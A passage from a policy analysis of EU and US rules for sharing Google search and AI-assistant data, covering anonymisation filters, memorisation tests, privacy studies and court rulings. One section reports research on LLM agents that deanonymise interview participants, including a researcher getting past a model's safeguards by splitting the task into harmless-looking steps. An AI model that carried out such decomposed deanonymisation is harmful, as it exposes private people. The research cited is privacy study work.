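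Smaller models for narrower tasks may lose less accuracy when trained privately. Google trains the models that predict the next word on its phone keyboard with differential privacy for each user's device. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than fifteen of these models were useful enough to launch. Their guarantees correspond to epsilons of roughly 4 to 16 at a delta of 10^-10. *Private Ad Modeling with DP-SGD* (Denison and colleagues, 2022) shows that noisy training can also produce useful predictors of ad clicks, which resemble search rankers. The method is therefore feasible for two kinds of model closely related to search models, though neither paper shows how much accuracy it would lose on rare queries.

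Unlike Google, a European recipient could not protect a whole person during training, because that requires knowing which records belong to the same person, and the recipient receives no user codes. It could protect only individual records or mini-sessions. Someone who makes five searches a day leaves nearly 2,000 records in 13 months, and the guarantee for all of them together would be meaningless. Protecting each record is still worthwhile, because without user codes the main danger is a single query that exposes its author. However, this would not protect someone who types the same revealing query every morning.

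Even weak noise can help in practice. Carlini and colleagues could not extract the secrets they had planted in the training data when they trained with an epsilon of around a billion, which gives no meaningful formal guarantee. Clipping, which limits each example's influence on training, had probably removed much of the effect of outliers on its own. A company receiving shared logs could use such a setting with little loss of model quality, but it would be relying on tests rather than a proof.

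### What a model inherits from its data

A recipient wouldn't need noisy training if Google had already released the data under differential privacy. Let A be Google's release procedure and F the recipient's training procedure. Take any set T of possible trained models, and let R be the set of releases that F turns into a model in T. Then, for neighbouring logs D1 and D2,

Pr[F(A(D1)) ∈ T] = Pr[A(D1) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D2) ∈ R] + δ = e^ε × Pr[F(A(D2)) ∈ T] + δ

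(If F uses random numbers, the same argument holds for each possible draw, and so for their average.) By this result, called the post-processing theorem, the trained model has the same epsilon and delta as the release, however large the model is and however hard somebody attacks it. The recipient can know this without testing the model.

A model trained on the Commission's dataset has no such guarantee, because the Commission's filters, like Google's 30-user rule, add no noise. Lison and colleagues prefer a rule that would require each whole record to be common to several people. That rule would give some protection, though weaker, because a model trained on such data could repeat only those shared records.

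The European filters do limit the privacy risk from trained models, because a model trained only on the shared file can't reveal more about Google's users than the file contains. If Google's software removes the address on Quern Lane, no model can learn it from that file. But the Commission accepts some remaining risk in the file because contracts bind the companies that receive it, and those contracts don't bind members of the public who query the finished model.

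### The European rules on models

The Commission deals with this mainly by restricting what recipients train. They may use the data only for search, so they may not train a general-purpose model on it, and Ted adds that they may not fine-tune one either. They also may not use the data to copy Google's results systematically. According to PPC Land, Google may also forbid them to look up answers in the dataset and serve these directly to users.

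The ban on training general-purpose models removes the worst case, because these models are the largest, write free text for anyone who asks, and often become the starting point for many other products. The boundary is less clear when a recipient builds a ranker by fine-tuning a small language model, as is common. A sensible reading is that the ranker's purpose determines its category, so it counts as a search model if it only ranks pages. A recipient might also use the ranker's scores to train its chatbot. It is unclear from the published accounts whether that is allowed, though little personal detail would reach the chatbot this way.

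The test before deployment applies to ranking, retrieval and chatbot models trained on the data, and the recipient must keep a record of each model and its results. The Commission added the test after the April draft, and a Wolters Kluwer article interprets it as a direct response to memorisation. The article says Alphabet must submit the evaluation, but PPC Land, working from the text of the decision, says the recipient must. PPC Land's account makes more sense, since Alphabet has no access to its competitors' models.

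The published accounts don't mention a test method or a pass mark. *Extracting books from production language models* describes the standard research method, which gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training text and checks whether it produces the other 50. This method would be nearly useless here because the Commission's limit for English queries is about 58 characters, or perhaps 15 tokens, so a whole query is shorter than the prompt. A recipient could run this test on every model and truthfully report a pass even if the models had memorized queries.

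A much better test would take little effort. A recipient has both the weights and the data, so it can calculate how probable the model considers each rare query and compare that with similar queries from outside the log. Google could also plant a few thousand invented queries in the dataset and identify them to recipients afterwards, so that recipients could measure exposure. For rankers, the tester could check whether a page rises much more for an exact rare query than for a reworded one.

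### Can a test show that nothing is there?

A test can prove that a model has memorised something, but not that it hasn't. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* argues that memorised data is in the model whether or not anyone extracts it. In 2023, for example, ChatGPT would have passed a test that used only ordinary questions, even though it had memorised some of its training data.

Recovering no planted queries limits the likely failure rate, but only for the attack the tester used. If Google planted 10,000 queries and a recipient could recover none, the true recovery rate for similar queries would probably be below 0.03%. At that rate, up to about 260,000 of the 873 million Irish queries that occur only once could still be recoverable. Most would identify nobody, but those that do identify someone might be more unusual than the planted ones, and so easier for a model to memorize.

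A model that passes a test can also fail it after later changes. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), cited in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026), found that fine-tuning made language models recall copyrighted books word for word. A recipient that fine-tunes an approved completion model for a new market should therefore test it again. The duty to evaluate a model before deployment arguably covers the new version, but an auditor would need to insist on the retest.

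The test is still worth requiring despite these limits. It would catch careless training, which is probably the most likely cause of a leak, and the risk is smaller for models that output only links. For completion models, I would also want another safeguard, such as having the recipient allow only suggestions that many people have typed. This would remove little of value, since a suggestion that suits one person in a million is hardly worth showing.

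### Does the deletion duty reach the weights?

PPC Land reports that recipients must erase the dataset after 13 months. It mentions duties to test trained models and keep records, but no duty to delete the models. Ted's summary also mentions erasing only the data. A ranker trained in 2027 could therefore stay in service long after its training data was erased. The yearly audits cover the dataset and anything derived from it inside the locked environment, so they may not cover a model that the recipient has moved to its public service.

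Regulators can order companies to delete models. In 2021 the FTC required Everalbum, a photo app, to delete users' photos and the face recognition models it had built from them. The European Commission had a reason not to require this, because a rival that had to discard its models every 13 months would gain much less from the data-sharing scheme.

Privacy law may still apply to the weights. The European Data Protection Board said in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data directly, or obtaining it through ordinary queries, is insignificant. The shared file contains the names of people others searched for, and recipients are responsible for that data under the GDPR, the EU's general privacy law. So if a completion model links someone's name to an illness, that person could have a claim against the recipient, even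 though the DMA's anonymisation rule doesn't protect them.

Deleting the data also makes it harder to check what the model has memorized. If a better attack appears in 2029, a recipient that has erased the 2027 data can no longer compare its model's output with the records. Planted queries would solve this because they describe no real person, so the recipient could keep them indefinitely.

As a compromise, regulators could require recipients to retrain from scratch on current data every year or two. Search engines need fresh data anyway, and Google builds its own systems from 70 days to 13 months of data. But if a company saves money by updating last year's weights instead, the new model retains some of last year's records. Those records tend to fade as training continues, though nobody has measured how fast in a ranker.

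### What American recipients may train

The American remedy is clearly meant to let recipients train models. It covers the data behind RankEmbed, Google's model for matching queries to pages, and that data has little use except to build a similar model. Mehta's September 2025 opinion appears to have no equivalent of the European ban on general-purpose training or the European test before deployment. He refused to make Google hand over Gemini's training data, but that doesn't restrict what recipients may do with the search data.

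Later that month Google (2025) asked the judge to add more limits to the final judgment, to stop recipients from selling or passing on its index and user data and from using its syndicated results and ads for other purposes. It also objected that the plaintiffs' draft would let them alone decide the privacy and security safeguards. A rule on memorisation would fit naturally among those safeguards, which matter more in the American case because the data is closer to raw and a model could store details that Google would have removed in Europe.

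## Studies of real assistant conversations

The Commission wrote its filters for search queries, which are short and usually make sense on their own. People write longer messages to AI assistants, and each message often depends on earlier ones. Several research groups have collected real conversations, which make it possible to estimate how much people reveal in them and how little would remain after filtering.

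### What the public collections contain

Two of the largest public collections of assistant conversations come from free chatbots that researchers put online. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations with 25 language models, collected between April and August 2023 from about 210,000 internet addresses. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) contains slightly more, all with OpenAI's models, from about 205,000 addresses. The LMSYS team relied on its website's terms of use for consent, while the WildChat team required visitors to accept an explicit agreement and then confirm it. Neither group of users is typical. Software flagged about a tenth of WildChat's user messages as toxic, most of them sexual.

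Messages to chatbots are much longer than searches. Queries in an old log from Microsoft's MSN search engine averaged 2.4 words, and 90% had fewer than five, according to an analysis cited in *Active Learning of Approximate LLM Ranking for Energy-Efficient Retrieval of Long Queries* (2026). The average LMSYS message has about 70 tokens (roughly 50 English words), and the average WildChat message has 296 (about 220 words). A minority of very long messages, probably with pasted documents or code, pushes up the WildChat average. Messages to chatbots that search the web are shorter, averaging about a tenth of the length of WildChat's in *Search Arena* (2025), a collection of 24,000 such conversations.

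One conversation can therefore contain more text than months of searching. The average user code in the AOL file had 32 queries, or about 80 words at MSN's average query length. The average LMSYS user typed about 100 words per conversation, and the average WildChat user more than 500. The reporters who found Thelma Arnold needed AOL's user codes to link her searches, but the messages in a conversation are already linked.

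Separate conversations in WildChat can also be linked. The dataset replaces each internet address with a code (a hash) and adds the user's state and browser details, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledged that researchers could use these to connect one person's conversations. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) does this with a later, larger release, in which 2.5 million conversations came from 1.8 million coded addresses, or about 1.4 per address. The link is weaker than AOL's because a household can share an address and a phone's address changes.

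### How often people disclose personal matters

*Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) ran a commercial detector of personal details on 5,000 English conversations from WildChat, one per IP address. The detector flagged more than 70% of them, although WildChat's creators had already removed the details that their own software found. GPT-4 also labelled the conversations by topic, and almost 15% touched on sensitive matters that these detectors aren't built to find, such as drug use or sexual preferences.

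The 70% figure overstates the exposure, because most of the items the software flagged were names of people and organisations, many of them from stories that users had asked the chatbot to write. But one was a real passport number. The researchers checked samples of what the software had flagged, not what it had missed, so the collection may contain more details of this kind.

*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) uses complete ChatGPT histories that people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan were paid to donate, which avoids the oddities of data from free research chatbots. A language model flagged 34.5% of the 1.24 million messages as containing personal information. A quarter of the flagged messages concerned work or education. Only 2% of them, or about 0.7% of all messages, contained a personal identifier.

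That is close to the 1% of queries in which DuckDuckGo's reviewers found personal information, though the definitions differ. People may not type names and numbers into chatbots much more often than into search engines, but they do type far more of the private details that become harmful once someone attaches a name to them.

Estimates of how often health comes up in assistant conversations vary widely because researchers count differently. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports health disclosures in about 21% of 179,057 ChatGPT conversations, but the largest categories of these disclosures are demographic background and lifestyle matters such as diets and workouts. In Zaman and Garimella's data, only about 1.8% of messages are about physical or mental health. The units also differ, since a whole conversation counts if it contains even one disclosure.

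### Guessing traits that users never state

Zaman and Garimella also tested whether removing explicit statements is enough to hide users' traits. They deleted every message in which a user stated an age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, then asked Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, to guess the traits of 1,057 users from what remained. They scored the guesses with F1, which combines the share of guesses that are right with the share of each group's members that the model finds (1 is perfect).

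The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket, compared with 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23 for always guessing the most common answer. Country was partly easy to guess because Brazilians mostly write in Portuguese. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the researchers removed place names, so some of the model's success may come from users mentioning their own towns.

The model labelled almost half of the women as men, often because they asked technical questions, and it placed none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age bracket. An advertiser or employer who relied on these guesses would learn private facts about some people and misjudge others.

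For 212 of the Indian participants, the researchers could compare ChatGPT histories with the same people's Google searches:

| Trait | Score from ChatGPT history | Score from Google searches |
|---|---|---|
| Age bracket | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Gender | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Religion | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Education | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Monthly income | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Voting preference | 0.52 | 0.46 |

Neither a person's search history nor their chatbot history is clearly more revealing. This weakens the common argument, made for example in *Sharing Search Data Under the DMA* (2026) by the Portuguese law firm MLGTS, that chatbot conversations are far more revealing than searches. But the comparison uses each person's whole history, and European recipients won't get anyone's whole search history. A single chat message probably does reveal more than a single search.

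### From a conversation to a name

Guessing that a user is a young man in Lagos doesn't identify him. Identifying him takes a linkage attack, which matches his data to another source that names him. In the Netflix case this required two computer scientists and structured data, but language models can now do it with ordinary text.

Much of the evidence comes from interviews published in December 2025 by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. An AI interviewer asked 1,250 professionals, including 125 scientists, how they used AI at work, and Anthropic redacted some details before publication. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used a simple model to pick out 24 scientists who mentioned published work, then had a model with web search look for the publications. It found the correct publications for six of the 24. Processing each interview took about four minutes and cost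 less than $0.50. Some of the publications were theses, which have only one author. Li avoided the model's safeguards by splitting the job into steps that looked harmless.

Li told Anthropic the next day. The company replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It changed the dataset's description to make the consent clearer, but had taken no further action by 8 January 2026.

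In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) ran a similar attack on 33 of the scientists. Their system named 11 people, and they judged nine of those names correct. Two teams then tried to identify people in all 1,250 interviews. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) counts 53 interviews that lead to one person or a small group, such as a paper's coauthors. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) counted fewer, 43 (3.4%), because they required the same person to come up in at least three of four runs. Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm any of these matches.

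Wen and Li generated 822 interviews from public facts about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, so that they could check the systems' answers. The five best systems identified 47 to 48% of these people. Three open models identified 15 to 28% without searching the web, using what they had learned in training. When the six strongest systems marked an answer as confident, it was right 89 to 97% of the time, so an attacker could use these ratings to discard most of the false matches without checking them by hand.

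Masking names did little to prevent identification, because a job description combined with a project and a date can identify someone without a name. On 143 interviews that at least one system had already solved, removing names and places with Presidio, the Microsoft software that WildChat's creators had used, lowered the average success rate from 75% to 62%. Replacing identifying facts with plausible false ones lowered it to 34%, but this also makes the text less accurate.

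These rates apply to people with a public profile. More than half of the sample were journalists, filmmakers, company founders or professors. The systems confidently and correctly named about half of the professors but only 6% of the actors. A stranger would be much less likely to identify a runner in Ballina who has never published anything, though her neighbours could still recognise her.

Lermen and colleagues measured how the number of candidates affects such attacks. They took 987 people who had linked their LinkedIn profiles to accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, and removed the names and links from the forum accounts. Their system then searched for each person's account among about 89,000. When set so that 99% of its matches were correct, it found 45% of the accounts, compared with 0.1% for a method modelled on the Netflix attack. At 90%, it found 68% among 1,000 candidates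 and 55% among 89,000, so adding many more candidates gave people little extra protection. The people in this test had chosen to link their accounts, so most pseudonymous writers would be harder to find.

In another experiment, more relevant to search data, they split Reddit users' comments about films into two sets and tried to match the sets. At 90% accuracy, the system matched 3% of users whose two sets had one film in common and 48% of those with ten or more. An attacker who holds single, unlinked search queries has as little to match on as in the one-film case, or less, while one who holds whole conversations has more, as in the ten-film case.

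Cost also gives single queries some protection. At Li's price, checking all of the roughly 25.7 million Irish searches from one day would cost up to $13 million. But an attacker could, as Li did, first use a cheap model to pick out the promising queries, which would probably include one like the deaf postman's.

### What Google must share from its AI products

PPC Land reports that the Commission treats Google's three main AI features differently. Google already included AI Overviews, the summaries above ordinary search results, in its 2024 dataset and must continue to share data on them. People often read these summaries without clicking anything, so time spent on the results page may be the best sign that a summary helped. Google must add AI Mode to the dataset, but only the first query of each session, with a placeholder for any image.

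The Commission held that Gemini is another way into Google Search and therefore in scope, despite Alphabet's argument that it was a separate product. But it postponed the terms because of "several specificities" in Gemini's internal processing, which are blacked out in the published text.

No other assistant provider appears to have such a duty. Google is the only search engine gatekeeper the Commission has designated (*Rolling with the Punches*, Wolters Kluwer, 2026), and the American judgment also binds only Google. OpenAI can therefore ask for Google's data without having to share its own. This could change if the Commission designated ChatGPT, since it already considers a chatbot with a search function to be a search engine.

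### What the filters would leave of a conversation

In an invented example, the woman in Ballina sends an assistant five messages, and Google applies the Commission's filters to each as if it were a search.

| Message | Characters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| I'm 41, on letrozole since surgery in Galway in January, and my knees hurt when I run. Is that normal? | 102 | Removed, because it exceeds the limit of 58 characters |
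| What about swimming instead? | 28 | Kept |
| My consultant says tamoxifen next. Is it easier on the joints? | 62 | Removed, because it exceeds the limit |
| Should I still run the Ballina 10k in May? | 42 | Kept |
| My bib number is 212, can I defer? | 34 | Kept |

The three surviving messages would reach the recipient as unconnected records in random order. The mini-session rule doesn't rejoin them because no message contains the whole of the one before. This protects her well, since the race and the bib number both get through but someone would have to link them to find her name. The recipient could learn a little about the race, but not what "instead" refers to or anything about running while on letrozole.

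Under the actual rule for AI Mode, the recipient would get nothing, because only her first message would be eligible and it is too long. If she had opened with "letrozole knee pain running", Google would have shared only that message.

Her case is probably typical. Nearly 80% of the messages studied in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) have more than 20 words, which usually means well over 58 characters. The rule against rare words also removes a larger share of longer messages. It removes 10 to 20% of distinct queries, which average about 28 characters, or perhaps five words. If the figure is 15%, each word has about a 3% chance of causing its query to be removed. At that rate, the rule would remove about half of 20-word messages and 80% of 50-word ones. The actual losses would be somewhat smaller, because rare words tend to occur together.

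The messages that pass are often incomplete. In *The Prompt Is Not the Query*, Tannenbaum (2026) examined 8,133 English conversations from a commercial collection and from PRISM, a research dataset. In conversations with at least five user messages, the first message contained only about a quarter of the user's distinct words in the commercial collection and 18% in PRISM. A budget, a location or a correction often came later. The last message wouldn't be a good substitute, because in about half of all the conversations it left out at least one kind of requirement or request that the user had raised earlier. Tannenbaum works for a company that studies AI search, but others can check the PRISM figures because that dataset is public.

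Google could set a separate, higher length limit for chat messages. The woman's first message would then probably pass the filter, since it contains no rare word, and the recipient would see her age, drug, month of surgery and hospital city in one record. The context that makes a chat message useful is largely the same context that identifies its author, so loosening the filter makes the data more useful but also makes people easier to identify.

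A better compromise might be to share the searches that the assistant runs instead of what the user types. Assistants usually turn a long message into web queries of fewer than 10 to 15 words, according to *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*. These queries, together with the pages the assistant chose, are close to what a rival needs to improve its own retrieval. They would need the same filters, because an assistant draws on the whole conversation when it writes them and could put several identifying details in one query, such as "letrozole knee pain Ballina 10k May". Nobody seems to have tested how many queries would pass the filters, or how many would identify someone.

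### The order to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations

A court has made one assistant provider disclose logs to opponents in a lawsuit, though not to rivals. The New York Times and other publishers sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. In November 2025, Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to produce a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations after removing identifying details.

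OpenAI objected that more than 99.99% of the sampled conversations had nothing to do with the case, and proposed to search the sample and hand over only the relevant ones. Wang rejected this on 2 December. She cited the sample's small size compared with the tens of billions of conversations OpenAI had kept, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order that restricts who may see the material. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026.

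The order only weakly supports giving such logs to competitors. The publishers' lawyers and experts needed to count copied passages, and they may use the conversations only for the case. They received a single sample of old conversations and answer to a judge who can punish misuse. A court can reasonably accept weaker de-identification for such a narrow use. A rival would receive new data every day, train products on it, and be able to match it against records of its own users.

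The two cases differ less for users, who had no say in either. A protective order also doesn't restrict what someone who steals the data can do with it. The sample consists of whole conversations, and Wen and Li's results suggest that some users would remain identifiable after their names were removed. If one conversation in 10,000 could be traced to its user, the sample would contain 2,000 traceable conversations.

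### Letting users move their own history

People could instead decide whether a rival gets their data. The GDPR gives them the right to get a machine-readable copy of the data they have provided to a company and pass it on. Article 6(9) of the DMA goes further by requiring gatekeepers to give users, and any company a user authorises, free and continuous access to data from the user's activity. Zaman and Garimella's study shows that this is practical, since its participants downloaded their ChatGPT histories through OpenAI's export function and their searches through Google's.

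Sharing assistant conversations with the user's consent has clear advantages over anonymised sharing. The rival receives the messages in order, with the context that the filters would remove. It could also use the history to serve that user better from the first day, which would make switching easier.

The weakness of voluntary sharing is participation. If 1% of people in the European Economic Area, about 4.6 million, shared their searches, rivals would receive a valuable sample of about 150 million searches a week, but few people change their habits unprompted. Payment would probably help, as it did when Allcott and colleagues paid Google users to try Bing. However, the people most likely to sell their histories would be those who need the money, and their searches would be a poor guide to everyone else's.

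A transferred history is also more dangerous than the Commission's dataset if it leaks, because it has the user's name on it and nobody has removed the sensitive parts. It often contains other people's private information too. The runner can consent to sharing her own diagnosis, but if she once asked an assistant how to help a friend through a miscarriage, the friend hasn't consented. A recipient could reduce this risk by importing only the conversations the user selects and asking separately before using them to train its models.

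## The legal record: do contracts and audits count as anonymisation?

People who move their own history to a rival have agreed to it, but nobody asks the people in Google's dataset, so Article 6(11) allows the sharing only if Google anonymises their data. Google and the Commission disagree about whether a contract with the recipient can count towards anonymisation. Google thinks "anonymised" describes the data itself, so only the filters count. The Commission also counts safeguards that make an attack less likely, as d'Entremont and colleagues do in their risk formula.

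### The wording of the two laws

The GDPR stops applying once data is anonymous. Under its recital 26, data is anonymous if no one could identify the person using "all the means reasonably likely to be used", given the cost, time and technology available. A recital is an introductory paragraph that helps courts interpret a law but creates no duties by itself. Recital 61 of the DMA uses much the same definition but, unlike the GDPR, also addresses whether the data remains useful.

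| Words in the DMA | Whom they help |
|---|---|
| Personal data "shall be anonymised" (Article 6(11)) | Alphabet, because the duty falls on the gatekeeper that hands over the data |
| Data is anonymous if "irreversibly altered" so that it no longer relates to an identifiable person (recital 61) | Alphabet, because a contract alters nothing |
| Or if the person "is not or is no longer identifiable" (recital 61) | Either side, because it depends on who is trying to identify the person |
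| Protection "by appropriate means, such as anonymisation" (recital 61) | The Commission, because it allows for other means |
| "Without substantially degrading the quality or usefulness of the data" (recital 61) | The Commission, because stronger filters remove more |

The article outranks the recital, but it doesn't define "anonymised", so a court will have to look at the recital anyway.

### Alphabet's case against contracts

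Alphabet relies on two legal opinions it commissioned, dated November 2024 and March 2026. According to PPC Land's summary of the opinions, identification must be practically impossible before the data leaves Google, whatever recipients intend or promise. Google's existing licence forbids re-identification and requires deletion within a year, but Google treats these terms as extra protection for data it already considers anonymous.

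Alphabet also objects that users would lose their GDPR rights and be left with a contract to which they are not a party. The woman in Ballina could not sue if a chatbot company broke its agreement with Google. The Commission's decision partly answers this by making recipients liable under the GDPR for any processing that results from breaking the contract. Her rights would therefore return after a breach, but she could use them only if she learned of it. The file contains no user names, so a recipient might not know whom to warn.

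Alphabet also argues that recipients will inevitably combine Google's data with what they already hold on the same people. "Inevitably" is too strong because, as Ted points out, a company caught doing this would lose the data and much of what it had invested in using it. But Alphabet adds that neither it nor the Commission could reliably detect secret re-identification, and the penalty deters only companies that expect to be caught.

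### What the EU's highest court decided in 2025

Both sides can draw on the Court of Justice's ruling of 4 September 2025 in EDPS v SRB. The Single Resolution Board, the EU body that deals with failing banks, had invited shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular to comment on its decisions. It replaced their names with codes and sent the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which never received the key. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, found that the Board should have told people that Deloitte would receive their comments.

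The court held that coded data is not necessarily personal data for everyone who holds it. If a recipient has no reasonable way to identify the authors, the data can be anonymous for the recipient but still personal for the sender. The risk of identification need not be zero. It can be insignificant because the law prohibits identification, or because identifying people would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and labour.

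The court accepts that the status of data can depend on who holds it, which weakens Alphabet's objection that a breach of contract would leave the data in an uncertain legal state. The ruling also helps the Commission's case because it is based on the actual recipient and allows a small remaining risk.

However, the court set two conditions. The recipient must be unable to lift the safeguards while it controls the data, and the safeguards must actually prevent it from identifying people, including by checking the data against other information. Deloitte had no key and, as far as the case showed, nothing useful to compare the comments with, but a search engine has its own logs. It also controls its separate computing environment, so its engineers could in principle remove the barrier. The Commission has to argue that contracts and audits make this so unlikely that the recipient is effectively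 unable to do it.

It is also unclear whether a ban in a contract counts as a legal prohibition. A promise to Google is not a law, but a binding Commission decision requires Google to impose these promises, and a company that re-identified people would probably breach the GDPR as well.

### Only the person who searched

The Commission also disagrees with Alphabet about whose data Google must anonymise. Article 6(11) covers any query, click and view data "that constitutes personal data", not just that of the people who searched. Recital 61 refers to "the personal data of end users". The Commission follows the recital, and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) agrees. Google's method for the 2024 dataset is meant to remove everyone's personal data from the query text, which helps explain why so little survives.

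Under the Commission's method, a full name that the software recognises stays in the data only if more than 50 signed-in users have typed it. Famous people's names tend to pass, but so do the names of private people who share them with many others. "Jane Murphy" would probably pass because many women have that name, while the full name of a private person with a rare surname would be filtered out. A common name identifies one person only when combined with other information, such as a town.

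The GDPR therefore still applies to the shared file, and recipients are legally responsible for the personal data in it. They need a lawful reason to process it and must answer people who ask to see or erase their data. They must also inform the people concerned, unless this would take disproportionate effort, as it usually would here. If "jane murphy ballina letrozole" got through, a recipient might hold health data about her, which the GDPR allows companies to process only under narrow exceptions. She would be entitled to complain but would have no obvious way to learn that the record exists.

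Google tells applicants on its programme's web page that the measures oblige it "to provide personal data to recipients". That is correct even on the Commission's reading, because the names of people others searched for remain in the file. But Google also says that only the recipients' data segregation then protects individuals from re-identification, which leaves out the filters Google must apply first.

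The Banco Popular ruling may also require Google to mention the recipients in its privacy notice, even if the file is anonymous to them. The court held that the duty to tell people about a recipient depends on whether the data is personal for the sender when it collects it. Google holds the original logs with accounts attached, so the same reasoning may apply.

*A Single Standard for Anonymisation* (2026), by the Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), reports a survey of 3,045 people in six EU countries. Of those surveyed, 71% did not know that EU law may require search engines to share data with competitors, and 66% expected their search history to stay between them and the provider. Half thought it likely that someone could trace anonymised search data back to them. CIPL is a think tank inside the law firm Hunton, and more than 85 companies help to fund it. The survey is still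 useful evidence that most users do not know the scheme exists, which makes it hard for them to use any rights they have.

### What the data protection authorities accepted

The Commission and the EDPB published draft joint guidelines on the two laws in October 2025. Under the draft, gatekeepers should choose the anonymisation method that keeps the data most useful. They should do so by altering the data, "complemented by organisational, administrative and contractual measures" that address the remaining likelihood of identification. The guidelines were still a draft when the Commission based its July decision on them.

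The EDPB's comments on the April proposal, which Talus sent to the Commission on 5 May 2026, accept this approach within limits. Contracts can help with anonymisation under Article 6(11) when they follow from binding requirements that the Commission imposes on the gatekeeper. Contracts alone are not enough, and the overall risk must be insignificant in practice. The Board called its comments highly contextual and said that similar measures might not be enough under the GDPR in other cases. It also said the comments should not be read as a general endorsement, partly because it had little time and information. National data protection authorities keep their powers, so they could still investigate Google or a recipient.

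The Board asked for the text to give technical measures a "prominent role" and to make clear that contracts address only the risk that remains after them. The July measures adopt the phrase "prominent role", as Wolters Kluwer notes. They also drop the April statement that the technical measures reduce the risk "to a residual level". The Knight-Georgetown Institute had complained that the draft never defined that level. The Commission's reasoning, published later, still relies on the concept and adopts the experts' three criteria for it, so the legal test for the filters has no numbers in it either.

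The Board was revising its general guidance at the same time. In December 2025 it held an online meeting with companies, law firms, campaigners and academics to discuss the consequences of the Banco Popular ruling (EDPB, *Report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation of 12 December 2025*, 2026). On 8 July 2026, eight days before the Commission's decision, the Board opened a consultation on new anonymisation guidelines to replace those of 2014.

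Under the 2014 guidance, the test was whether someone could still single out a person in the data, link records about that person, or infer something about them. On a strict reading, the shared dataset would have had trouble passing the singling-out part of that test, since nearly half of the filtered Irish records are unique. An approach that considers who holds the data and what they can realistically do with it is more favourable to the Commission. The final guidelines could therefore strengthen or weaken the decision while the courts are reviewing it.

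### One standard or two?

CIPL argues that "anonymised" should mean the same in the DMA as in the GDPR. The DMA is a law about markets and does not override the GDPR, which protects a fundamental right, so a special meaning for search data would create two standards for the same word. CIPL does not ask for zero risk, and it reads the Banco Popular ruling as a test of whether the actual recipient could identify people. It wants technical measures to be decisive, with contracts as reinforcement.

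That is close to what the Commission says it has done. More importantly, CIPL proposes that whatever balance the authorities accept for search data should also apply under the GDPR generally. Companies that share or sell data could then cite the Google decision to argue that contracts count towards anonymisation. The EDPB tried to prevent this by tying its approval to the Commission's binding order. An ordinary data seller has no such order, no regulator choosing its filters and perhaps no audited customers. A single standard would be tidier, but it could lower protection elsewhere instead of raising it for search.

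Similarly, the Wolters Kluwer commentary warns that if the DMA allowed weaker anonymisation than the GDPR, EU lawmakers could weaken a fundamental right in any area by passing a specialised law. It concludes that the July changes improve the Commission's chances of meeting the GDPR standard, but that it is uncertain whether they are enough. One reason is that a query made only of common words can still be unique, like the deaf postman's.

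digidata, in *Anonymous Enough to Share, Personal Enough to Police?*, objects that the Commission merges categories that the law keeps apart. The last step from risky data to data that is safe enough to share depends on institutions, because it turns on who receives the file, what else they hold and what happens if they break the rules. This describes the scheme accurately. It doesn't prove that the scheme is unlawful, since the Court of Justice also looks at the recipient's circumstances, but it does mean that calling the data "anonymised" is misleading shorthand. The same file could be anonymous on an audited company's servers and personal data on a thief's laptop.

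EU lawmakers may settle the question themselves. The Commission has proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, that would change how the GDPR treats anonymised and pseudonymised data.

### What recipients must agree to

A recipient must pass an eligibility check before it gets the data. It must have 50,000 monthly users in the EU and either have offered search there for two years or, if it is younger, have raised more than €50 million. It must not be under EU sanctions or controlled by a country that poses a serious risk to security or data protection. It must keep the data in the European Economic Area or guarantee equivalent protection elsewhere.

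Alphabet carries out this check. Wolters Kluwer objects that judging a foreign state's control over a company is a job for public authorities, which have intelligence and diplomatic sources that Google lacks. Google also has a commercial reason to turn competitors away. The criteria are fairly concrete, which limits Google's discretion, and the Commission can itself exclude a company on public security grounds. Alphabet had also warned that foreign governments, particularly the United States, could use intelligence laws to seize the data. The rule on transfers addresses this only in part, because an American recipient may have to obey an American order even if its servers are in Europe.

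The contract then sets conditions on how the company handles the data. The table lists the main ones, with a judgement of what each could stop or reveal.

| Condition | What it can stop or reveal | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility check | Fake search engines set up to get the data | Anything an eligible company does later |
| Separate environment in which nobody can query the data together with other datasets | Automatic matching with the company's own user records | An employee who reads a record and looks the person up elsewhere |
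| Ban on linking records or trying to identify people, even if the attempt fails | Projects that need code, approval and several staff | One person's curiosity |
| Access logs that name the user or system | Large exports, and unusual access by one account | A suspicious search that looks like ordinary work |
| No copies on staff devices | Careless copying | A photograph of a screen |
| Deletion after 13 months | Old data still sitting in the approved systems | A copy that nobody recorded |

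Recipients must also use phishing-resistant logins, give staff only the access they need, and report breaches to the authorities. These are sensible defences against data theft.

A contract can also deter misuse without detecting it. Most employees won't look up a neighbour if they know the system records their name with every search. Nobody has measured the size of this effect for search data, so any figure for the chance of an attack is a judgement.

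### What an audit can find

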